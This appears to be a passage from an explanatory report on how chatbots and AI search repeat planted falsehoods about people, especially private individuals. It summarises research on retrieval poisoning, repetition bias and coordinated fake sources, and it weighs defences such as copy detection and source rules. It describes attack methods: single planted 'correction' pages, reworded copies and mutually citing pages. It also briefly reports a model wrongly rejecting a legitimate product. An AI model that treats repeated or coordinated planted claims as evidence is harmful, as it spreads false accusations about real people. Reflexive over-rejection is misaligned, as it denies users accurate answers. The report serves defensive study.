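The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, but only 76% of the rest. Some of that difference probably arises because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which also attract other reliable reporting. Wack told NPR about a related finding that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Still, the models repeated the specific vocabulary of published corrections when those corrections were available during training, which suggests that the fact-checks made some difference.

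This route is slow because a correction has to enter a later model's training data. Web search should be faster, but models don't always find the correction or use it well. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already assessed. Web search improved performance only moderately, even though the fact-checks were online.

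### Claims that the cited pages don't support

Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, measured a different kind of error, in which an AI Overview makes a claim that its cited pages don't support. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 trending queries and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. They used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 factual claims and check each one against the pages that the Overview cited. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of a sample of 100 verdicts.

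The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of claims. For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the claim; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the cited pages conflicted with each other. Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, so 58% of them had at least one unsupported claim.

The true rate may be lower because the researchers didn't collect pages from social media and video platforms, which Overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between the Overview and the check. Google told NPR that Overviews sometimes draw on several pages and run related searches in the background. That may explain where an unsupported claim came from, but readers still won't find the claim in the cited pages.

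A low rate on this measure would not rule out retrieval poisoning, because a planted claim counts as supported if an Overview repeats it accurately. The 11% and the failure rates in the propaganda tests therefore measure different problems, and an answer can have both.

### How little the tests cover private people

These tests use material that states, politicians or the news had already made prominent. PolitiFact assesses political claims, and more than half of Xu and colleagues' queries were about sport. The people named in the audits' published examples are mostly politicians such as Lai. Sadeghi describes one false claim about someone less prominent, a Ukrainian interpreter who had supposedly fled to Bulgaria. Mistral's chatbot repeated it and cited Pravda. But that story also served a state's purposes, and NewsGuard investigated it.

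Several findings suggest that chatbots would repeat falsehoods about a private person more often than these averages indicate. They did worse on thinly reported Taiwanese news, on claims that nobody had fact-checked and on details that only one network had published. All three conditions would apply to Marrowfield, and fact-checkers are unlikely to investigate a rumour about a floor layer.

Other factors could make a chatbot or AI summary less likely to repeat a falsehood. Developers may have trained their models to be more careful about accusing a private individual than about describing a petition. A summary may also not appear. Google showed an Overview for 16 of the 32 trending queries that began with "was", as the customer's question does, and for fewer than one in ten queries about law and government. Nobody has measured the net effect of these influences when the question is about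 a private person.

The chance that a customer reads a planted lie about a tradesman also depends on how many tradesmen have had lies planted about them. The audits don't measure that number, because they begin with a falsehood that is already online. Researchers can't ethically publish false accusations against a real person to study the effect. They can invent a person, as Reboot Online did with Fred Brazeal, but that experiment didn't produce a rate.

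## Why do models believe repeated claims?

Laboratory experiments can measure how often a model accepts a false claim, which tests of deployed chatbots don't. Researchers write false reports, often about invented people, and give them directly to the model. Most of these experiments skip the search engine, but they can show whether the rate changes when the model reads one page, several copies of it or several pages that seem unconnected.

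### One page can be enough

Much of this research goes back to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024). RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a retriever selects from a collection. *PoisonedRAG* showed that a few planted documents could lead a model to give an answer the attacker chose. Its usual method can plant several documents per question, so that planted text fills more of the model's limited context.

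*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only one document per question, which presents the falsehood as a recent change to a previously accepted answer. The attack succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and question set.

The test favored the planted document in two ways. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the document had little competition. One question set normally comes with about 2.7 million documents, but the researchers indexed fewer than 130 genuine passages for its 100 questions. So little competition would be unrealistic for a question about a head of state but is fairly realistic for one about Tobin Marrowfield.

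Presenting a falsehood as a change probably matters more for famous people, because a model's knowledge of them may be out of date. There is no accepted answer about Marrowfield to overturn, so a plain accusation might work just as well.

The tests by Dong and colleagues also used one bad page, but placed it among genuine search results. Their cases were split equally between misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful advice and injected instructions. When each model read the results of a single search, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 18.4% of the time, about a fifth of the rate for GPT-4.1-mini. When GPT-5 could run its own searches, the rate fell to 5.0%.

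More elaborate searching didn't help every model. GPT-5-mini had a rate of 4.9% when it ran its own searches but 16.1% in the "deep research" set-up, which had helped GPT-4.1-mini. This is probably because the set-up answers each part of the question from a single search, and GPT-5-mini did much worse with a single search than with several.

The researchers tested 15 models in September 2025, and misinformation succeeded 78.3% of the time on average with a single search. The bad page did less damage when the model received more search results, presumably because genuine pages diluted it.

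### Repetition against authority

If one page is often enough for a model to accept a claim, repetition matters most for models that need more than one. Such a model might not accept a claim from a single anonymous website, and *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tests whether repeating the claim changes that.

The researchers started with 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. One table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987, with every other detail the same. The researchers attributed each table to a fictional government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, then asked the models for her date of birth. The models couldn't have learned about Sarah Kim or the sources in training, because none of them exist.

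The researchers ran the test on 13 open-weight models, whose parameters are public, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to each answer, first without sources and then with them. The change in probability is the model's source preference. For example, a model might give the 1986 date a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when a civil registry gives that date and a social media user gives the other. Its preference for the registry would then be 20 percentage points. Models often favour a table because of its position, so the researchers tested both orders and averaged the results.

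The overall order of trust was government, then newspapers, then individuals (private people and social media users). Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Every model preferred a table with a source to one marked as having none, and models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

This order is reasonable, but it no longer held when the social media claim appeared twice. To find out why, Schuster and colleagues tested conflicting claims from a government agency and social media users in three ways.

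- **Two users, two tables.** Two different users each had a table with the same answer, so the government agency faced a true majority. The models' preferences shifted towards the users by 33.9 points on average, and every model now favoured the social media answer.
- **Two users, one table.** The researchers named both users above a single table. The majority was still two to one, but the text appeared only once. The average shift was 6.2 points, and the models continued to favour the government.
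- **One user, two tables.** The same user's table appeared twice, so there was no majority. The average shift was 30.0 points, and every model favoured the repeated answer.

Repeating the text therefore made a large difference even without a second person, while adding a second person made little difference unless the text was also repeated. This is repetition bias, a model's tendency to favour a claim because the claim appears more often in its input. Schuster and colleagues compare it to the illusory truth effect in humans, who tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, sometimes even when its source is unreliable. The comparison doesn't establish what causes the bias inside a model.

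The model's preference for government sources wouldn't protect Marrowfield, because there is no official page about him. When the researchers gave no source for either table, repetition bias was even stronger.

The models also rarely abstained when the evidence didn't settle the question. In a separate test, the researchers gave them two contradictory tables with no sources and offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, which was clearly the best answer. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave it an average probability of 59.4%, the highest of the 13 models. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave it 0.2%.

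These results come from multiple-choice questions about tidy tables, which the models had to answer without reasoning step by step. A model that reads whole web pages and reasons before answering may behave differently.

### Copies, outlets and wording

When a customer asks about Marrowfield, the model will usually find an accusation that nothing contradicts, rather than two conflicting records. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested a situation much closer to this in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*.

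Metales and colleagues wrote 80 false claims about invented people, such as where a person was born, and attributed reports of these claims to invented news outlets. Four models then judged whether each claim was true. When shown no report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. The table gives the share each model accepted in the main tests.

| Reports shown to the model | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
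|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical reports from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

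The two smaller models accepted claims far more often when they saw reprints of the same report. Three copies raised acceptance from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. For phi4, 55 of the 80 verdicts changed from false to true, and none changed from true to false. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report, so copies could barely raise its acceptance rate. Removing copies before the model reads them, which a later section covers, can't do much to protect a model like that.

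Models accepted true and false claims about invented people at almost exactly the same rate. Their training included nothing about these people, so their answers depended almost entirely on the reports. They were much less likely to accept a claim that contradicted a fact from their training. Three copies raised phi4's acceptance of such claims from 7% to 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. This supports the earlier point that a model's training gives famous people some protection.

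The true-or-false format partly hid how much copies affected Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rise from 64% to 76% wasn't statistically significant. But when the researchers let it answer "Unsure", it accepted only 11% of the false claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. A chatbot can always say it isn't sure, so these figures are probably a better guide to what a careful system would do.

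#### How many outlets?

When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, but phi4 still accepted 62%. Llama 3.2 seems to have responded only to how many outlets appeared to make a claim, while phi4 seems to have also responded to repetition.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Schuster and colleagues, whose 13 models included a Llama 3.2 of the same size. Repeating one user's table was enough to change that model's preference. This may be because Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two answers, so even a slight influence could change the choice, while Metales and colleagues showed models a single claim, which they could reject. It may also matter that Metales and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.2. The disagreement makes it unwise to name either repetition or the number of outlets as the single cause.

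It makes little practical difference to Marrowfield whether models respond to the repeated text or to the apparent variety of outlets, because somebody who puts the same accusation on three websites supplies both.

#### Rewording and famous names

Rewording a report makes copies look like separate reporting without adding any evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of claims after three identical reports and all of them after three differently worded ones. Llama 3.2 accepted fewer claims when the reports were reworded, 34% compared with 71%. If stronger models tend to respond as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, an attacker has good reason to reword reports, and any language model can do that in seconds.

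Famous news sources were less persuasive than one might expect. When the researchers attributed three identical reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The identical wording may have made the models less likely to accept the reports, since rival news organisations don't normally publish the same text, but the result doesn't establish this.

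More copies of a false claim didn't always make models more likely to accept it. Llama 3.2 and phi4 both accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Text length can't explain the drop for phi4, because it still accepted 93% of claims when the researchers mixed three copies with seven unrelated reports.

A claim's content matters as well as its presentation. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt an outside error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible. A story about a tradesman who took deposits and committed fraud is more plausible than one about a president who died of rabies. But a model might be more careful about a false conviction than about a false birthplace, which harms nobody. Metales and colleagues didn't test accusations.

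### Models from 2026

Most of the models in these experiments are older than those now deployed. Llama 3.2 and phi4 date from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 from 2025. Two studies tested newer models, but both used questions about products and services instead of people.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, most of them from 2026, on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the top ten search results with pages that promoted a chosen brand. Overall attack success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, and the rate for GPT-5.4-mini was 0.8%.

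The overall rates understate the danger of false agreement, because they include attacks through hidden text and misleading search snippets, which almost never worked. Breaking the results down by type of attack gives a clearer picture:

| Planted material | Average success across 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One page that imitates an authoritative institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages of different kinds that agree without citing each other | 24.8% | 72.7% |
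| Three pages that agree and cite each other | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Coordinated sources are pages that somebody made to support the same false claim, but that don't cite or copy one another. Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often as the number of distinct sources grew, but not when the same source appeared more often.

Schuster and colleagues found a different result in older models, which favoured a repeated answer even when the same user's table appeared twice. Newer models may have become less sensitive to plain repetition. The difference could also come from the task, since these models read search results and could search again, while the older ones chose between tables. Either way, the remaining weakness is harder to fix. A system can delete identical pages fairly easily, but it can't delete pages merely because they agree, since honest reports of a real conviction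 agree too.

Pages that cite each other were the most successful attack on average, though they should add little evidence, because a page that repeats another's claim is not a second source. Gemini 3.5 Flash endorsed the promoted brand in 75.0% of these cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the main test, but this may partly reflect a general reluctance to endorse unfamiliar things. In a smaller test on add-on software for AI agents, it rejected OpenClaw, a legitimate product, in eight of ten cases where nobody had planted anything. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. GPT-5.4-mini had resisted almost everything in the main test, so a good score on one kind of question, such as finance products, is weak evidence of how a model would handle another, such as a rumour about a floor layer.

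*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of apparent support. The researchers added 770 planted pages about invented brands to a collection of about 72,000 real ones. They kept the number of planted pages and the false claim the same, and changed only the presentation, from a bare assertion, to a claim within an ordinary guide or review, to a claim with ratings, certifications and user feedback that seemed to confirm it. The ten agents they tested became worse at recognising planted evidence as the apparent support grew.

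According to Bi and colleagues, in March 2026 television investigators made up a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and planted expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it. Several chatbots then recommended the tracker.

Agents that could search and open pages for themselves endorsed fewer invented brands than agents that received all the material at once, but they weren't consistently better at recognising the planted evidence. An agent can avoid a fake brand without noticing that it is fake, by finding a real brand that looks better. A question about Marrowfield has no competing answer to prefer, so the agent has to recognise that the accusation lacks support.

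### Do warnings help?

Schuster and colleagues tried to reduce repetition bias by instructing their models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the bias, but in most cases not enough to restore the original order of trust. Further training, which a later section covers, worked better.

Dong and colleagues found that reminding models about unreliable websites was largely ineffective. A separate filter, which used GPT-4.1-mini to check the search results before the answering model read them, caught 44.2% of the planted pages and roughly halved the attack success rate. Although GPT-4.1-mini could recognise some doubtful pages as a filter, it still repeated bad material when it wrote the answer itself, even with the reminder.

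Schuster and colleagues asked models, as a standalone question, which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models stated the same preference that their behaviour had shown, but more strongly. A model may therefore explain soundly why a civil registry is more reliable than an anonymous user, then follow the anonymous user because that user's claim appeared twice.

Warnings gave limited protection in the 2026 studies too. Chen and colleagues tested a cautionary prompt on three models and found that attacks succeeded less often but still sometimes worked. Bi and colleagues found that a cautious prompt made agents look up independent evidence more often, but agents that had already accepted a fake brand rarely dropped it after checking. An answer can therefore describe several rounds of checking and still be wrong.

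#### When the model knows the source

A general warning leaves the model to work out which pages to doubt. Metales and colleagues tested a more specific warning, which stated that all the reports were reprints of the same wire story and counted as one source.

Three reprints of a story add little evidence to the original, so a model that used the note correctly should have accepted about as many claims as it did after a single report. The note made no significant difference for Llama 3.2 and phi4, which continued to treat the reprints as confirmation. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 79% of claims after three reprints but only 20% after ten.

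Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims after three reprints with a note about their shared source, but accepted 64% after a single report with no note. So it treated the shared source as a reason to reject a claim, rather than counting the three reprints as one report. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person.

This would be a serious fault in a system that answers questions about real people. News agencies supply the same story to many papers, so coverage of a real fraud conviction could easily consist of one agency story and its reprints. If Marrowfield really had been convicted, a model that behaved like Gemini 2.5 Pro would tell the customer the report was false.

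The forced choice between yes and no is partly to blame. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim that came with the note, which is a defensible response to one unverified report about a stranger. A system that allows only yes or no would make the model falsely deny claims it had reasonably doubted.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) also found that an instruction can weaken evidence that isn't a copy. It cites earlier work in which statements about sources reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. That would lower a belief of 50% to between 47% and 49%, a far smaller change than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

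Accurate information about sources is also hard to obtain. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when the origin is unconfirmed. In the tests by Metales and colleagues, false notes about sources mattered mainly when they lowered belief. Describing copies as independent reports didn't significantly raise acceptance for any model. But when a note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. A fraudster could exploit this by persuading a model that several honest investigations were rewrites of one story.

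## How much is agreement between sources worth?

Three pages that accuse Tobin Marrowfield of fraud can justify strong belief or almost none, depending on how the pages came to exist. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how large the difference is. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

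Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 becomes odds of 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, because it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

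### Three reports, or one report three times

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 people in Marrowfield's position has a fraud conviction, and that a report of a conviction is 20 times more likely to appear if the conviction is real. One report raises the odds of a conviction to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. The probability is still low because people without a conviction are so much more common that even occasional false reports about them outnumber the true ones.

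Three independent reports each multiply the odds by 20, or by 8,000 in total. The odds become 8,000 to 999, a probability of about 89%. This multiplication is valid only if, among people with no conviction, a false report by one reporter doesn't make a false report by another more likely. Reporters who each read the court file come close to meeting this condition.

If the second and third pages just copied the first, they add no evidence, because they would exist whether or not the conviction was real. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so belief in the conviction stays at about 2%. Some models nevertheless treat such copies as confirmation.

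Copies are also common in honest news. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, most came from news agencies, syndication, or sharing between papers with the same owner. A reader who counted each outlet as a separate source would often overcount the evidence, even if nobody had lied.

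### The ceiling

Coordinated sources cause a bigger problem, because their pages needn't resemble each other. Let *c* be the probability that, if a claim of this kind is false, somebody runs a campaign that fills the search results with pages supporting it. Then even if honest reporters never make mistakes, the probability of finding a full set of agreeing pages for a false claim is at least *c*. That probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and the numerator is also a probability, so it can't exceed 1. Agreement therefore can't multiply the odds that the claim is true by more than 1/*c*, however many pages agree.

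If *c* is 1%, agreement can multiply the odds by at most 100. The odds that Marrowfield was convicted then rise from 1:999 to at most 100:999, which is a probability of about 9%.

| Agreeing pages | Independent reports | Copies of one report | Possible campaign, *c* = 1% | Possible campaign, *c* = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 2% | 7% | 28% |
| 3 | 89% | 2% | 9% | 82% |
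| 10 | over 99.9% | 2% | 9% | 91% |

These figures are based on the assumptions that a real conviction always produces every report and that, without a conviction or a campaign, each report appears 5% of the time. The first assumption favors the accusers. If a real conviction would fill the results with probability *r*, the limit falls from 1/*c* to *r*/*c*. A small-town floor layer's conviction might have only a 1% chance of attracting that much coverage. If *c* is also 1%, *r*/*c* is 1, so a full page of accusations leaves the estimated probability of a conviction at 1 in 1,000.

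The limit is on how far agreement can move a belief, so the starting point still matters. The customer may be asking because a neighbour mentioned a court case. If that justifies starting at 1 in 50, the same hundredfold increase in the odds takes belief to 67%.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found a similar limit for police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. From earlier experiments, they estimated that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise that probability to 95%.

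Beyond a certain point, extra witnesses who identify the same suspect reduce confidence in his guilt. Honest witnesses often disagree, so unanimity among many witnesses suggests a biased line-up. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses still provide weaker evidence of guilt than three. The researchers mention an ancient Jewish rule that acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge had found him guilty.

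### What is a realistic value for *c*?

The natural way to estimate *c* is to take people about whom a claim is false and count how many have faced a campaign promoting it. Nobody has done this for private people, and even for politicians the estimate depends heavily on the claim.

DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, more than twenty sites linked to the network reported, without evidence, that Zelenskyy had told Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". For a false claim that embarrasses Zelenskyy and suits Russia, *c* could easily be 10% or more, so agreement among unknown sites can multiply the odds by at most ten. For a false claim that he had visited a particular bakery, *c* would be tiny.

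According to The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages*, sites full of machine-written articles repeatedly publish false reports of celebrity deaths, often to earn advertising money. So *c* should be higher for a report that an actor has died than for a report that the same actor has changed agents.

Marrowfield has to worry about people with a grudge, not propagandists or advertisers, and most people with a grudge never build a website. That suggests a *c* well below 1%, but nobody knows how far below. Anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 seems defensible, and the ceiling rises from 9% to 99% across that range, so anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing *c* to fit.

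In the earlier example, a model should be more than 90% sure before repeating an accusation. If the accusation starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 9,000 to reach that threshold. Agreement alone could do that only if *c* were below about 1 in 9,000, which nobody can currently establish for a floor layer.

The value would also change once AI systems relied on it. If people learn that a chatbot accepts any accusation that three pages agree on, more of them will think it worthwhile to publish three pages, and *c* will rise.

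### Evidence that is hard to fake

The ceiling moves when the evidence includes something that most campaigns couldn't produce. Let *s* be the share of campaigns that could produce it. The maximum multiplier then becomes 1/(*c* × *s*). For another blog post, *s* is close to 1, so the post changes almost nothing. Suppose instead that only one campaign in 1,000 could insert a false conviction into a court's own online records. With *c* at 1%, finding Marrowfield's conviction there raises the ceiling from 100 to 100,000, and the highest possible belief from 9% to 99%. (This leaves out clerical errors and other men called Tobin Marrowfield.)

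Because *s* depends on the evidence, a system doesn't need a precise value of *c* to choose which evidence to look for. For any plausible *c*, one record that is very hard to plant is worth more than fifty extra pages that are easy to plant.

### The two-source rule

Journalists have long had a rule about agreement between sources, but applying it takes more than counting them. The BBC's *Sourcing Text and Pictures*, a guide for its journalists, starts from the principle that a story should have two independent sources, then lists exceptions. A BBC correspondent is generally reliable enough to be the only source, and so is an Associated Press report of a White House statement. In breaking news, a single source may be enough if the story clearly attributes the claim and labels it as unconfirmed.

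In its *Standards & Values*, Reuters also prefers two or more sources. It tells reporters to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive, and requires special authorisation for a single-source story. The anonymous source in such a story must be trusted and have direct knowledge.

On 8 January 2011, NPR relied on two sources without direct knowledge when it reported that the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords had died after being shot in Tucson, Arizona. She was alive and in surgery. NPR's executive editor, Meyer (2011), explained in *Editor's Note* that both sources were governmental and that one was in the county sheriff's department. Meyer told an interviewer in WNYC Studios' *The Rush to Report* that the other was in a member of Congress's office.

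NPR initially stood by its false report that Gabrielle Giffords had died because it had two sources, according to MPR News' *More gaffes revealed in incorrect Giffords report* (2011). A friend waiting with Giffords's mother outside the operating room begged for the reports to stop. The NPR host Scott Simon, a friend of Giffords, later objected that neither source was in a position to know. In terms of Bayes' rule, each source had a likelihood ratio not far above 1, so the product of the two was also small.

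CNN, Fox News and The New York Times soon reported her death too, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2011), so for a time four national news organisations agreed. Arizona's local media had better sources and never reported that she had died, according to a later Poynter article (2012). A system that preferred the majority, or the more famous names, would have wrongly answered that she was dead.

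Nobody planted that story, so the rule can fail even when nobody is lying. It does worse against people who coordinate. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which half of the true claims had only one source. Requiring two sources that hadn't copied each other rejected all of those single-source claims and accepted every lie that two colluding outlets told.

The rule works better for journalists than it would for a chatbot, because journalists can gather new evidence. The BBC guide says they can no longer wait for a second source and must find one, for instance by making a phone call. A reporter could call the court and ask about Marrowfield. A search-augmented model usually finds only what someone has already published, and that person may be the one with the grudge.

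### One person with many names

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in peer-to-peer networks, which store each file on several strangers' computers so that one dishonest stranger can't destroy it. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), pointed out that this protection fails if one attacker pretends to be several strangers. He proved that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

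Recommendations don't solve the problem. If a network accepts any newcomer whom ten members vouch for, ten dishonest members can bring in as many fake newcomers as they like. Links and citations serve as recommendations on the web, and one person can make many pages that link to and cite each other.

According to Douceur, two parties can directly prove that they are distinct only by performing a task that one party couldn't perform alone. Even this only limits an attacker, because somebody with ten times the minimum resources can pose as ten parties. The network must also test everyone at once, or the attacker can reuse the same resources to pass each test.

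The number of websites that publish an accusation doesn't show how many people are behind it, because one person can build any number of websites one after another. Reporting from a courtroom while a colleague interviews a victim in another city would be better evidence that more than one person is involved, but a website can falsely claim that its reporters did this.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* concludes that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate these attacks completely. Certification depends on a central authority that gives each party exactly one identity. The web has no such authority for publishers, and even if it did, two different people could still agree to tell the same lie about Marrowfield.

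### Does variety help?

Without certification, an AI search system could treat variety as a sign of independence and give more weight to a claim that appears on many domains or in many countries. This works best when variety is hard to fake and few honest reports lack it.

A domain name typically costs a few dollars a year, and software can fill the site with articles. NewsGuard has identified 3,006 AI content farms, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and the total is growing by 300 to 500 a month. But requiring several domains to agree would reject a true story that only one local paper had reported. Suppose the paper reports half of all local fraud convictions and falsely reports one for 1 in 10,000 innocent residents. Its report has a likelihood ratio of 5,000 and alone raises belief in Marrowfield's conviction to 83%. With *c* at 1%, a hundred unknown sites can't raise it above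 9%.

Other outlets may soon repeat the paper's story, which makes it look better supported than it is. The BBC guide warns journalists about agency stories that seem to come from a local newspaper, and tells them to confirm the facts or get additional quotes before publishing. It explains that publication by the BBC would make the story seem more credible.

Separate owners are a little harder to fake than separate domains, but registration services can hide an owner's name and an attacker can invent several, so two unfamiliar names are a poor reason to assume that two articles have different origins. Counting each owner as one source would also treat two papers from the same group as one, even when each had sent its own reporter. Ownership is more useful for finding connections, because a shared owner is a good reason to suspect that two articles have the same origin.

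**Countries and languages.** Coverage in many countries and languages was expensive to fake before machine translation, but it no longer is. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* counted 140 subdomains in late 2024 and early 2025, aimed at more than 83 countries and written in minority as well as official languages. The story about Zelenskyy's call with De Wever also appeared in several languages. A rule that rewarded international coverage would have favoured that network over every honest local paper. For Marrowfield, foreign coverage should arouse suspicion, since a Portuguese news site would have little reason to cover a floor layer in a small town in another country.

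Agreement between different types of outlet, such as a news report, an official notice and an encyclopedia article, can be misleading. Georgiev (2025) describes an operation called Doppelganger that regularly clones the websites of news outlets and public institutions. CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, so even a genuine encyclopedia can pass on a network's material. Because it is much easier to copy the look of a court's website than to publish at its real address, a system should judge the type of outlet by its verified address. Even then, requiring several types would penalise an ordinary conviction that appears only in court records.

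**Dates of first appearance.** Several accusations that appear on the same afternoon may come from a campaign, but a real verdict produces the same pattern. A patient attacker can avoid the pattern by spreading publication over months. Backdating is easy if a system relies on the date printed on the page, and harder if it checks when an archive or search engine first recorded the page. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which an independent source that is slow to update looks like a copier. For example, a weekly paper that sent a reporter to a trial could lose credit because it published six days after a daily paper.

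Combining these rules hinders an attacker less than one might expect, because the same software can produce new sites, translations and staggered dates. Each added rule also puts obscure but true stories at a greater disadvantage. If the only journalist at a trial was a local paper's court reporter, the true account has just one domain, owner, country, language, type of outlet and date.

### Shared mistakes

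A different approach is to look for signs that sources have a common origin. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses shared errors as the sign. There are usually many ways to be wrong, so two sources that give the same wrong answer have probably copied, whereas two that agree on a true fact may both simply be right. Berti-Equille and colleagues compare this to a teacher who suspects two pupils of cheating because they chose the same wrong answers on a multiple-choice quiz.

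Suppose each source makes its own errors 20% of the time, every question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. The probability that two independent sources give the same wrong answer to a question is then 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 100, or 0.04%. If one copies the other, the probability is about 16%. One shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, while one shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2. If the initial probability that one source copies the other is 20%, a single shared error raises it to 99%.

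This calculation requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is often what the system is meant to determine. The researchers' algorithm starts by counting votes to guess the truth, then uses that guess to identify likely copiers. It gives their votes less weight, guesses again, and repeats the process.

Researchers tested the copy-detection algorithm on author lists from 877 online bookshops. For 100 books whose covers they could check, a simple majority vote gave the right authors for 71, and the best version of the algorithm gave them for 89. That version also considered each shop's accuracy and how similar the author lists were, so the improvement didn't come from copy detection alone.

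They also simulated liars who tried to get one false answer accepted against 25 ordinary sources. Even 1,000 liars failed when they also copied all their other answers from one another. Six succeeded when they copied only half of their other answers and chose the rest at random, because this made them look independent. Four were enough when they copied 80% of their other answers from a source that was accurate about everything except the lie. Getting five lies accepted this way took more than 700 liars, because each additional shared error helped expose them.

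The method may not help Marrowfield much, because it works best on sources that answer hundreds of the same questions, and three new websites about one floor layer may have little in common except the accusation. Whether an algorithm treats the three sites as agreeing on the truth or sharing an error will depend on whether it rates the accusation as true. Smaller details may help settle this, since sites that all misspell his street in the same way or give the same impossible court date probably have a common origin. Honest newspapers that reprinted one careless press release would also share its mistakes, and a system would be right to count them as one source too.

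## Which technical defences work?

A planted page about Tobin Marrowfield can influence an answer only if the search engine returns it and it passes any filter between the search results and the model. A developer can try to block it at each stage, but the same defences may also discard true pages, and someone as obscure as Marrowfield may have only one or two of those.

### Spam rules at the search engine

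Search engines faced coordinated manipulation long before chatbots. In the 2000s, pranksters got Google to return George W. Bush's biography in searches for "miserable failure" by linking to it with those words. Fortune (2024) reports that Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to stop such "Google bombing". Those pranks left an obvious trace because many sites used the same odd link text, but a false article in ordinary prose may not.

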